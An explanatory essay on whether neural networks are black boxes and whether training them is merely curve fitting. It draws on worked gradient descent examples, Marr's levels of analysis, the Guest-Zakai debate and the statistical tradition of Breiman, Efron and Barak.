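# Are neural networks black boxes, and is training them just curve fitting?

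## What a neural network computes and what training changes

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Programmers write the arithmetic but don't choose the parameters. An automatic procedure called training adjusts them little by little until the program's outputs come close to the right outputs for a collection of examples. Neural networks recognise faces, translate text and play chess, and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks too.

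People often call a neural network a black box because nobody can fully explain how it arrives at an answer, even though anyone can observe its outputs and an engineer can read every parameter. Others reply that networks are not very remarkable, because training is only curve fitting. Curve fitting means choosing a function's parameters so that its outputs match given data, as a statistician does when fitting a line to points on a graph. Much of the argument about AI is about whether this description leaves out anything important.

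### Neurons and layers

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and one more number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves the sum z unchanged if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side. The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next, so the whole network is one function composed of many simpler ones.

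The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) begins with a single neuron that has no nonlinear step, which it treats as the simplest neural network. Its example estimates the price of a house as one weight times the house's area, plus another weight times its age, plus a bias. This is linear regression, which goes back to Legendre in 1805 and Gauss in 1809.

Without the nonlinear step, extra layers would add nothing, because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to one layer, just as multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6. With the nonlinear step, two neurons are enough to compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x), whose graph is a V with its point at zero. More neurons give more bends, and a large enough network can follow practically any continuous curve as closely as one likes.

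### Fitting a line by hand

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the targets. It does this by gradient descent, which calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

The model y = wx has one weight, w, and can be trained on two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 4). It fits both points perfectly when w = 2. Gradient descent can start from w = 0, where the model outputs 0 for both points. The errors are then −2 and −4, and the loss, which is the mean of their squares, is 10. For any w, the errors are w − 2 and 2w − 4, so the loss is 2.5(w − 2)². The graph of the loss is a bowl with its bottom at w = 2, and its slope is 5(w − 2). At w = 0 the slope is −10, so increasing w lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the slope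 by a step size and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 0 to 1.

| Step | w | Outputs for x = 1 and x = 2 | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 and 3 | 0.625 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 and 3.5 | 0.156 | −1.25 |

Each step halves the distance to 2 and so cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous value. The weight gets arbitrarily close to 2 but never reaches it. The engineer chooses the step size. At 0.4, the same rule would move w back and forth between 0 and 4 forever, and any larger step size would make the error grow.

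For a straight line, a formula gives w directly: the sum of the products xy (2 + 8) divided by the sum of the squares of x (1 + 4), which is 2. Zhang and colleagues explain that almost nothing of interest in deep learning has such a formula, which is why engineers use gradient descent. In practice they compute the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at a time, often between 32 and 256, because going through all the data for each step would take too long. The loss of a deep network also has many low points, while the loss for the line has only one. This causes less trouble than it might, since practitioners seldom struggle to reduce the loss on the training examples. They find it harder to achieve generalisation, which means good performance on examples outside the training set. Why a network with more parameters than data points can generalise at all is a separate puzzle.

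### From the line to a language model

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) shows that little of this procedure changes when the model produces language. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, fit a small language model and everything needed to train it into 200 lines of Python. He wrote that "everything else" in larger systems "is just efficiency." The model has 4,192 parameters and is trained on about 32,000 first names.

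A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text from the tokens before it. In most language models a token is a word or a piece of one, but in microgpt it is a single letter. For the name "emma", the model has to make five predictions: e at the start, m after "e", m after "em", a after "emm", and the end of the name after "emma". Nobody has to label the data, because each target is the next token in the text. The training loop in Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026), a summary of the code, runs the model, computes the loss, finds the slope of the loss for every parameter and adjusts each parameter slightly. This is the loop that fitted the line, with a more refined rule for step size. Models at full scale use the same loop, according to *microgpt demystifying llms*, which describes the changes needed to get from Karpathy's file to ChatGPT.

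The most obvious change is size. On 27 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the 2.8 trillion parameters of its model Kimi K3, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). The company's own description, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, nearly all of which contain 896 parallel blocks called experts. In each of these layers the model selects 16 experts for each token, so about 104 billion parameters take part in each prediction. Anyone may download the parameters, though a person reading one per second would need nearly 89,000 years to read them all.

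Layers also make each parameter's effect depend on other parameters. In y = wx, the weight w is the steepness of the line. With two neurons in a row, y = v × max(0, ux), neither weight has such a plain meaning on its own. Any pair of positive numbers whose product is 2 fits both data points exactly, such as u = 1, v = 2 or u = 2, v = 1, so nobody could say what u stands for without looking at v. This dependence also affects training, since a small change in u has a large effect on the output when v is large and none when v is zero. Programs therefore calculate the slopes by starting from the output and applying the chain rule of calculus backwards, layer by layer, a method called backpropagation.

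The line also has one correct number for each input, while a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 160,000 tokens for Kimi K3. The loss on one prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one hundredth gives 4.6. Since the same words can continue in several ways, the average loss cannot fall to zero. If a phrase in the data continues with "blue" three times out of four and with "grey" once, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.56, and the model reaches it by giving "blue" a probability of three quarters and "grey" one quarter. A language model therefore fits a table of frequencies with a row for every possible beginning of a text, and the training data contain no examples for most of the rows.

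The two kinds of loss are closely related. Zhang and colleagues prove that minimising the squared error is the same as choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, provided that measurement errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The language model's loss applies the same principle directly to tokens.

Companies then train their chat models further. Part of this is more next-token prediction, on sample conversations, so Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, still calls the result autocomplete. Another part is reinforcement learning, which has no given text to match. The training program scores answers the model has produced, and gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more probable.

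### Marr's three levels

A person can know all of this and still not know how a particular network does a particular thing. The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to sort such questions in his book *Vision* (1982), which distinguishes three levels at which one can understand any machine that processes information: the task, the algorithm and the physical implementation.

A conventional chess program, one that people wrote line by line, has a task, an algorithm and an implementation that are easy to identify. Its task is to take a position and return a move that helps it win. Its algorithm is the steps and representations it uses to choose that move. It might follow every line of play three moves deep, add up the pieces at the end with three points for a knight and five for a rook, and choose the line with the best total. Its implementation is the code and the processor that runs it.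 Another program could perform the same task by looking up positions in an enormous table of past games. Anyone who wants to beat these programs needs to know which algorithm each one uses, because the searching program will miss a trap that closes on the fourth move, while the table is useless once the game reaches a position that nobody has played before. Neither weakness follows from the rules of chess, and looking for them in the processor's voltages would be hopeless.

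Marr's own example was a cash register. Its task is addition, and its algorithm, which adds the last digits first and carries, may be the same one a child uses with a pencil, though the child and the machine share no parts. Marr's earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), described four levels, with mechanisms such as adders and memories on a level of their own. In both versions, Marr warned that the levels are only loosely related. Physicists do not describe the pressure of a gas with an equation for each particle, and Marr thought that knowing the individual neurons would reveal just as little about what a brain is doing.

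*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme of task, algorithm and implementation to neural networks. The task is the training objective, which people know exactly because they wrote it down. The implementation is the weights and neurons. Training produces the algorithm, which programmers never specify.

Knowing what task a network was trained on can help predict its errors. Ku and colleagues describe work in which R. Thomas McCoy and others argued, from the training objective alone, that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on problems where that should make no difference. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fit this prediction. When it had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29,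 presumably because people write the number 30 more often. It decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the hidden message was a likely sentence and in 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Today's models are far stronger, so these percentages are out of date. The reasoning correctly predicted where the errors would fall, but it did not explain what steps GPT-4 used to count letters.

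The word "algorithm" can be ambiguous here, because a network involves two. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) recounts that earlier researchers applied Marr's levels to the learning process, where the algorithm is the learning rule, such as gradient descent. One can also apply them to the trained network, which no longer uses gradient descent. For the line, the training algorithm is "step downhill and repeat", and the finished model's algorithm is "multiply by 2". Anybody can read the finished algorithm off the line's single weight, but doing the same for a network with trillions of weights is a research problem.

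### What "just curve fitting" can mean

Someone who says that a language model is just curve fitting may be making any of three claims, and two people can argue over the phrase without noticing that they mean different ones.

The descriptive claim is that the training procedure fits a function. Readers can check this in the training code, which repeatedly computes the loss and its slopes, then adjusts the network's weights by a small step.

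The explanatory claim is that calling training curve fitting explains what trained networks can do. On this view, a person who knows the data, the loss and the arithmetic knows the essentials. In Marr's terms, the task and the implementation are enough, and the level between them contains nothing of great importance. Gyges fully accepts the descriptive claim but rejects this one, calling the phrase "just statistics" "correct but misleading". Gyges compares it to saying that rivers are just water, which tells a person almost nothing about any given river. A defender might answer that people can understand rivers quite well without a map of each, since they all run downhill.

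The limit claim is that a fitted model cannot go beyond the patterns in its data, and so cannot reason, understand causes or discover anything. This claim is about abilities, so a person can accept it without knowing what happens inside a network, or reject it while agreeing that training is entirely curve fitting.

The two data points show why the limit claim appeals to people. The line y = 2x and the curve y = x² − x + 2 both pass through them, so the data can't be used to choose between the two. Between the known examples, where prediction is interpolation, they nearly agree: at x = 1.5 they give 3 and 2.75. Far outside, where prediction is extrapolation, they differ widely, giving 20 and 92 at x = 10. In the worked example, the engineer ruled out the curve before training began by choosing a model that could only be a straight line through zero. The engineers of a large network choose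 a family of functions flexible enough to include both curves and countless others, and those who make the limit claim hold that nothing in training will reliably pick out the right one beyond the data.

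## Whether the people who build neural networks understand them

Calling a neural network a black box implies that even its builders don't understand it. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, think this is wrong. Olivia Guest is a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Her earlier paper with Andrea Martin, *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (2025), criticised the way scientists use neural networks as models of the brain. The 2026 preprint makes the broader criticism that people have begun to talk about neural networks in the same way that "mysterianism" treats the human mind, as something human beings cannot understand. Guest and colleagues call such talk "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst", because people made these machines.

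The preprint appeared in May. In June Alon Zakai, a Google software engineer with a doctorate in neural computation, replied on his blog with *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*. He quotes the preprint at length and agrees with much of it.

### The case that builders do understand

Guest and colleagues argue that engineers know the structure of neural networks "because we designed and built them". Engineers also know what a network is for and which function it has to approximate, namely the one that takes the inputs to the target outputs.

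Networks still surprise their builders all the time. Guest and colleagues answer that every computational system does this, "from pendulums to databases". A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, obeys equations that fit on a few lines, yet two swings that start almost identically soon look very different. We still say that physicists understand pendulums. This is a good point, because people who talk loosely about AI often treat a failure to predict as a failure to understand.

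The comparison with logistic regression applies to the network's individual neurons. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for turning a number into a probability. For example, if the chance that a student passes an exam after x hours of study is 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 10)/2)), the student has a 50% chance at 10 hours, 73% at 12 hours and 88% at 14 hours. A single neuron can do the same calculation if it multiplies x by a weight of 0.5, adds a bias of −5 and passes the result, z, through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) instead of max(0, z). Statisticians understand logistic regression well. In a passage that Zakai quotes, Guest and colleagues ask what changes "when there are many hundreds or thousands" of such units.

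They do admit that people fail to understand one thing, "the data compressed or stored, lossily or losslessly, inside the model". They compare a network to a database, or to a library that has scanned its documents and made them searchable. A reader who wants to learn something from the library studies the documents and has no reason to study the paper or the search software. On this view, a network also just stores data, and whatever remains unknown about it is a fact about the data.

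Many experts say that nobody understands these systems, and Guest and colleagues blame salesmanship. "Understanding" has no technical definition in such statements, and they argue that people have borrowed the word to sell AI "through mystification". Zakai grants that a start-up's chief executive who professes ignorance may be advertising, and that some enthusiasts wrongly infer "it could be conscious" from "nobody knows how it works". But a bad motive for saying something doesn't make it false, and the charge of salesmanship fits other speakers badly. Surya Ganguli, a physicist and neuroscientist, writes that "we hardly understand how it works" in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026), an academic essay calling for more basic science. According to Henry's *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026), the physicist Barak Shoshany told a university audience that AIs are black boxes in a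 talk about existential risk.

### What an opponent needs to know

Zakai accepts that engineers know everything on Guest and colleagues' list. In Marr's terms, the list covers the task and the implementation but not the algorithm.

Suppose a player wants to beat a conventional chess program and knows only what is on the list. The list doesn't include how far ahead the program looks, so she can't tell whether a trap that takes four moves to close will work. She can find out by looking for the limit in the code or by trying traps of different lengths against the program. Either way, she learns something useful that was not on the list.

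Guest and colleagues could answer that search depth is a detail. A programmer who has forgotten the depth still understands the program, just as a physicist who hasn't measured a pendulum's length still understands pendulums. Zakai agrees that nobody needs every detail. But the forgetful programmer knows the program's method and is missing only one number in it. Engineers who train a network to play chess from examples don't know its method either. They never specified whether it should search, memorise positions or do something that no chess programmer has thought of, so they can't be sure it even has a search depth. Even if they trained it on the games of someone who always looks two moves ahead, it might just memorise those games and blunder in other positions.

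The phrase "designed and built" therefore describes only part of how a network comes about. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says instead that networks "aren't built; they're grown". A network's way of playing chess, for example, develops during training rather than being designed.

The database comparison has a similar weakness. Zakai imagines a database that pairs chess positions with the player who went on to win. Its developer then adds a hidden feature that handles positions that are not in the database by trying all possible moves two levels deep. If every line ends in a win for the same player, the program reports that win, and otherwise it reports a draw. The user cannot tell whether the program looked up an answer or worked it out, and someone could read every entry in the database without learning about the search. If a network is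 a database, nobody wrote or documented its method of answering queries.

A network that has "compressed" its training games may also have learned an algorithm. If it trains on more games than it can store, it must keep something shorter than the games. For example, it might keep only a point value for each kind of piece, and so give the same score to any two boards with the same pieces. This is a very lossy way to compress the games, but it's also an algorithm for judging positions, including ones that nobody has played. Zakai concludes that asking how a network compresses its data is the same as asking what algorithm it uses. Larger networks often play better than smaller ones trained on the same games, so the games alone can't explain how well a network plays.

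### From one neuron to many

A very small network can show what a group of neurons adds. Its two inputs, x and y, are each 0 or 1, and its output should be positive when exactly one of them is 1 and zero or less otherwise. No single weighted sum can do this. With weights u and v and bias b, the sum is ux + vy + b. When both inputs are 0, the sum is b, so b must be zero or less. When only one input is 1, the sum is u + b or v + b, so both must be positive. Adding them gives u + v + 2b > 0, and since b is not positive, u + v + b must be positive too. But u + v + b is the sum when both inputs are 1, which should be zero or less.

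Two neurons can compute exclusive-or with the formula max(0, x + y) − 2 × max(0, x + y − 1), which gives 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 0 when both are 1. Each neuron is as simple as before, but one now counts the ones and the other cancels the count when it reaches two. Someone who knew only what a neuron is would not know that these two divide the work this way.

With two neurons, anyone can work out the arrangement from the weights, so the example does not refute Guest and colleagues. Zakai's argument is about much larger numbers of neurons and draws on physics. The rules for how two billiard balls collide also apply to many balls, but physicists still learned a great deal when they developed statistical mechanics, the theory of how very many particles behave together.

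Henry gives the example of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Scientists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why. The worm is harder to understand in one respect, because the diagram omits much about how each connection behaves, while engineers know every weight in a neural network exactly. But the example shows that people can know all of a system's parts and still be unable to answer the main questions about it.

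The two sides also use the word "mechanistic" differently. Guest and colleagues hold that someone who understands a single unit already has a mechanistic understanding of many. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says a mechanistic explanation must do more, identifying the parts and showing how their interactions and organisation produce the behaviour. A person can get such an explanation of a mechanical clock by opening the case and watching. Kästner and Crook (2024) write that how a neural network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs "often remains unknown".

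### Three meanings of "black box"

Sometimes people who call neural networks black boxes are complaining about secrecy. A person who sends questions to a company's model over the internet sees only the text it returns. Henry attributes this to limited access rather than to the technology, because anyone who has the weights can read the network's internal state layer by layer. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, is not a black box in this sense.

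Others mean that the computation has too many steps for a person to follow. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) quotes a 2009 definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys that covers this case and others. A process is "epistemically opaque" to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". A network can therefore be less opaque to an engineer than to a customer, and research can make it less opaque to both. The definition is strict, since not knowing one element is enough to make the process opaque. Buijsman and Durán think neural networks easily meet it, because the networks have too many weights for anyone to monitor in training or inspect afterwards.

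"Black box" can also mean that nobody can describe the algorithm. This is different from having too many steps to check, though people often confuse the two, and a system can have either problem without the other. A conventional chess program may examine millions of positions before it moves, far more than a person could check, but its programmer can still describe the method in a sentence. Karpathy's microgpt, by contrast, needs only a few thousand multiplications to predict a letter, which a patient person could do by hand in a few days. After following every step, that person might still have no idea why the network assigns a higher probability to one letter than another after "em".

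Under Humphreys's definition, a missing algorithm makes a process opaque only if the algorithm counts as epistemically relevant. Zakai disagrees with Guest and colleagues on more or less this point.

For some purposes the answer may not matter much. Buijsman and Durán describe a view, which Durán helped develop, that people can be justified in believing a reliable computer model's output even if they cannot follow its steps. Evidence of reliability includes validation tests, the model's track record and expert knowledge. But it can be hard to know where the reliability ends. In one case they discuss, researchers trained a network to replace part of a climate model. It was highly accurate on its tests but failed when sea-surface temperatures rose by more than 4°C, which was outside its training data. Researchers found this limit by testing, but tests only find the weaknesses that somebody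 thinks to test for.

### Hill's white box

Zakai assumes that it makes sense to want a description of the algorithm. Robin Hill, a computer science lecturer at the University of Wyoming, had questioned this three years earlier in *Bigger than a Blackbox* (2023), a post on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The computer scientist Matt Welsh had written there that nobody understands how large AI models work, and Hill asked what it would mean to understand them.

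Hill gives the example of a network that recognises dogs. People look inside it for neurons that stand for a wet nose, ears or fur, and call the network mysterious when they find none. Hill sees no reason to expect such neurons. People can recognise a dog without being able to say how, and perhaps they go by the gait or the tilt of the head. There is even less reason to expect a machine to use the features that people name. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and nobody would expect to find those in a network. Hill concludes that a network is a "number-crunching white box" in which everything is visible, and that it looks mysterious only when people try to force its results into familiar concepts.

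The argument does show that the lack of a "wet-nose neuron" doesn't mean something uncanny is going on. It is weaker as a reason to stop looking, because a description of an algorithm need not use everyday concepts. Nobody can see search depth on a chessboard, and physicists had to invent the concept of entropy before they could explain much of what gases do. Researchers can also check whether neurons match human concepts, and Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire says that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, October 2026).

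### Facts and the word "understand"

The two sides agree that an engineer can read every number in a network, knows what its training rewards and often cannot predict its output. Hill also accepts that people fail to put what a network has learned into their own terms, but doesn't count this as a failure to understand. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "understand" means. Zakai admits this, and says that Guest and colleagues' definition isn't wrong but is only one of several that scientists use. Engineers understand neural networks about as well as physicists understand the double pendulum, but not in the way the chess player needs to understand her opponent.

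There is also a factual disagreement about what training puts into a network. Guest and colleagues, as Zakai quotes them, call networks "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations. If they are right, there may be little of interest to learn about a network beyond its task and its arithmetic, and understanding it as people understand a pendulum would be enough. Zakai replies that a large enough network can in principle carry out any algorithm, though he concedes that nobody has shown whether training finds the more interesting ones.

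Zakai illustrates the uncertainty with a scene from a fantasy story in which a soldier shouts at a man called Crevyzik to run. A language model summarised the scene correctly, although such an odd name almost certainly appears nowhere in its training text. The model may work out the grammar of the sentence and treat the name as a placeholder, like x in algebra. Or it may combine many correlations between words. Zakai finds the first explanation easier to believe but says that researchers still contest the evidence. The two explanations describe different computations, and we can't determine which one the model performs by defining "understand".

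## The argument that machine learning is statistics at scale

Guest and colleagues call neural networks statistical models to make them seem less impressive. Some statisticians call them that simply to describe their place in the history of statistics, since people in the field have fitted functions to data for two centuries. Statisticians also argued about black boxes long before chatbots existed.

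### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman pictured nature as a black box that takes in inputs, such as a patient's test results, and produces an outcome, such as survival or death. One culture of statisticians assumes a formula for what happens inside the box, such as a straight line plus random noise, and estimates the formula's parameters. The other culture treats the inside as unknown and accepts any function that predicts well on data held back for testing, however opaque. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second, which also included many people in other fields who used neural networks.

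One of Breiman's examples used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 measurements for each. Predicting that every patient would survive would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method of the first culture, was wrong 17.4% of the time on patients left out of the fitting. A random forest, Breiman's favourite method, was wrong 12.3% of the time. It builds many decision trees, each from a random sample of the patients and with a random choice of measurements at each branch, and predicts the outcome that the most trees predict.

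Breiman wanted to show that the forest could provide information as well as a better score. Doctors like logistic regression because it gives each measurement a readable weight, and here the weights suggested that measurements 7 and 11 mattered most. But a logistic regression that used only those two was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than predicting survival for everybody. Breiman shuffled the values of one measurement at a time among held-out patients and recorded how much the forest's errors rose. Measurements 12 and 17 stood out, and they were so closely correlated that a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%.

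The data set is small, and the gap between logistic regression and the forest is about eight patients. Still, the example shows that a model can be easy to read and misleading. It also shows that people can learn something from a model nobody can read, although shuffling reveals only which inputs matter, not how the forest uses them.

In another experiment, Breiman trained one small neural network 100 times on the same data, with new random starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 different low points of the loss. All had about the same error on test data, but each gave a different picture of how the inputs were related to the output. This is awkward for the explanatory claim, because someone who knew the data, the loss and the arithmetic still couldn't have predicted which picture a given run would produce. A defender could reply that the differences hardly matter if all 32 predict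 about equally well.

### Efron's objection and later concession

Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford, objected in a comment printed with Breiman's essay. He said the essay looked to him like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". Efron wrote that the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses, but the doctor who first studied the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease. He added that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes." Breiman answered that physicists accept equations for molecules even though the equations are extraordinarily hard to interpret, and then do their best to extract usable information from them. He wanted statisticians to do the same with their most accurate models.

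Nineteen years later, Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, conceded that Breiman had been "more prescient than me". Prediction algorithms had taken over much as Breiman expected. Efron placed these algorithms in the tradition of Gauss and of Francis Galton, who worked on regression in the 1870s, and described neural networks as essentially elaborate logistic regression programs. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020), in *Discussion of Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution by Bradley Efron*, went further, seeing a continuum between the old methods and the new.

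Efron still had some doubts, and he tested them on data from 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer. He randomly divided the men into a training half and a test half. A random forest given the activity of 6,033 genes classified 50 of the 51 test men correctly, using 348 of the genes. When Efron deleted those 348 and grew a new forest from the rest, it made no errors, so the genes the first forest used were little help in understanding what causes the disease. This weakens Breiman's case for extracting information from accurate models.

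Efron then trained a forest on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested it on the 51 with the highest. This time it made 12 errors. He suspects that researchers had enrolled the men in that order and that their methods changed slightly over time. The random division had hidden the problem because it gave the forest training examples from every stage of the study. Efron wrote that he would worry about recommending the original forest to a friend concerned about prostate cancer.

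The result gives some support to the limit claim, since a model that interpolated almost perfectly did much worse a short way outside its training data. Older methods can also lose accuracy on new data. Efron describes a logistic regression that predicted which sick newborns would die, and its error rate rose from 20% to 22% on the following year's babies. That is a much smaller rise, but two examples can't show that readable models generally lose less accuracy.

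### Empirical risk minimisation

The case for calling machine learning statistics rests on more than ancestry. A statistician who fits a regression and an engineer who trains a network are usually solving the same problem, known as empirical risk minimisation. Given n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ, they look for the function f that makes this total as small as possible:

(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + R(f)

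The first term is the average loss on the examples, or empirical risk. The goal is a low average loss over the whole population that the examples came from. Nobody can calculate that, so modellers minimise the empirical risk and check the result on other examples. The second term, R(f), is an optional regularisation term that penalises functions the modeller would rather avoid, usually complicated ones.

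For the line y = wx and the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the average loss was 2.5(w − 2)². Suppose the modeller adds a penalty of 2.5w² to discourage steep lines. At w = 2 the loss is 0 but the penalty is 10. Their total is lowest at w = 1, where each is 2.5, so the penalty halves the slope. It doesn't help with two exact points, but with noisy data a smaller penalty of the same kind can stop a model from fitting the noise. Statisticians call this method ridge regression, and engineers who train neural networks call the penalty weight decay.

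The formula also describes a language model's next-token training, where x is the beginning of a text and y is the next token. The formula is the same regardless of how many parameters or layers f has.

Much of the vocabulary translates too. In the 1990s the statistician Robert Tibshirani drew up a joking glossary of the two fields. In such a glossary, a network's weights are parameters, learning is fitting, and generalisation is performance on a test set. A few words need care. UBC MDS, a data science programme at the University of British Columbia, warns its students that "regression" in machine learning means predicting a continuous quantity, while statisticians also use it for predicting categories. But a difference in usage doesn't mean the two fields are doing different things.

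The descriptive claim is therefore very strong for any training that uses a fixed set of examples. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model's own behaviour helps determine which examples it gets.

### Davis on function approximation

Zack M. Davis, a programmer, thinks the language of fitting covers this case as well. Davis wrote *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation* (2024) for LessWrong, an online forum where many members fear that AI could destroy humanity. The post jokingly avoids the usual vocabulary, calling neural networks "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximators". Davis later explained that many of the forum's readers picture deep learning as evolving an animal to do one's bidding, while textbooks describe a set of techniques for fitting statistical models to data. Davis wants people to think about how a model's outputs interpolate that data.

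The post's main example is a program that learned to play Atari video games. An older method, Q-learning, keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each move. Each cell holds the score the program can expect after making that move. Describing a situation in Pong takes six continuous numbers (the positions of the two paddles, and the ball's position and velocity), so the same situation almost never comes up twice and most of the table would stay empty. In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, which gives similar estimates for similar situations. Davis thinks "we swapped out a table" is a very different story from one about evolving brains.

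Davis claims that people should look to the training data when a network surprises them. Davis also accepts that nobody has a mechanistic understanding of how networks perform tasks, that this could be a grave risk, and that a fitted function might even turn out to contain an agent, since "function" is such a general term.

Davis had already tested this idea in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between the optimistic Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. They discuss a program that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of a video game level. When someone moved the coin, the program still went to the right. Simplicia finds this unsurprising, because "get the coin" and "go right" were equivalent in training, and she says that moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels is enough to fix the problem. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted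 that failure. This is a good question for anyone who holds the explanatory claim, because the training data fit both rules equally well. The data therefore explain why the program could go wrong, but not why it learned one rule rather than the other.

A commenter on the function approximation post raised a related problem by comparing two tasks. In the first, a hidden rule picks a few positions in a string of ones and zeros, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1. The rule can be stated in one sentence, but if the answers are slightly noisy, a neural network must be enormous to learn it. The second task is to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Scientists struggled with this for decades, and networks learned to do it. Both tasks are function approximation, so calling them that doesn't help predict which one a network will learn. Someone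 replied that the first task may be harder than it sounds and the second easier, since evolution found proteins that fold. That may well be right, but the explanation relies on details of the two tasks, not on the fact that both are function approximation.

### Barak's comparison with teaching

The computer scientist Boaz Barak grants that deep learning uses nearly the same mathematics and code as statistical model fitting. But in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, he argues that the results look more like those of teaching a student a skill, such as computing derivatives. By "statistics" he means the classical kind found in textbooks, which he says many statisticians have moved beyond.

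Barak has a historical reason for distrusting the classical picture. In 1992 Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat argued from the bias-variance trade-off that general-purpose networks would fail at hard problems of perception. The trade-off is the balance between a model too rigid to fit the truth and one too flexible for the available data. The three researchers thought people would have to build the important properties in by hand. They were wrong about this, although they had described the training procedure correctly.

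Barak's first contrast concerns diminishing returns. In many statistical problems, halving the error takes four times as much data. If a model needed 10,000 examples to reach 90% accuracy, it would need roughly 30,000 more to reach 95%. More data brings finer distinctions rather than new abilities. A student, by contrast, may do exercises for weeks and then suddenly get the idea. Barak points to language models that improved abruptly on some tests as they grew, though he cautions that his plots show only three sizes of model. Even if such jumps are real, the descriptive claim still holds, because the training program was still lowering an average loss. But the jumps would be evidence against explaining a network's abilities with the classical rate of improvement. Statistics also has thresholds. Efron shows that in an idealised gene study, accurate diagnosis becomes possible only when the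 number of informative genes grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of useless ones.

The contrast is weaker for mixed data. Suppose that half of the examples follow y = 2x and the other half y = −2x, with nothing to show which is which. The best single line is y = 0, which is wrong for both halves. A student who practises both algebra and calculus doesn't end up with a useless average of the two, and Barak observes that networks trained without labels also benefit from diverse data. But the line fails only because the source of each example is missing. If another input supplied it, an ordinary regression could fit both halves exactly. A text usually contains plenty of clues about what kind of text it is, which may be why mixing does language models so little harm. Efron also lists mixed data as normal for modern prediction algorithms and uniform data as typical of traditional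 regression. The contrast therefore counts against an older expectation about which data sets are suitable, but it refutes neither claim.

Barak's best evidence is that people can reuse what a network has learned. Engineers can train a network on unlabelled pictures, for instance by hiding part of each picture and having the network fill it in. They then fit a simple linear classifier to the network's internal representations of the pictures, using labels such as "cat" and "dog". This second step is textbook statistics, but Barak says the "magic" happens in the first, which uses no labels.

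Both steps minimise a loss, so the descriptive claim again holds. The explanatory claim is much weaker here, because "it was fitted to fill in missing parts" doesn't explain why the same numbers should help separate cats from dogs. Statisticians do have a precedent, as Breiman recounts, because they had long reduced many variables to a few informative features and used those for prediction. Deep learning differs in that training finds the features, and people then have to work out what they are.

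The last contrast is how much the choice of loss matters. In classical statistics it can matter a great deal. If one number has to summarize incomes of 20, 30 and 100, the mean, 50, gives the smallest average squared error, while the median, 30, gives the smallest average absolute error. Barak says the choice matters less for neural networks, as long as engineers make reasonable choices, just as students can learn the same mathematics from different books and exams. In work with Yamini Bansal and Preetum Nakkiran, he joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with labels. The combined network lost little accuracy, which suggests that two quite different losses had led to compatible representations.

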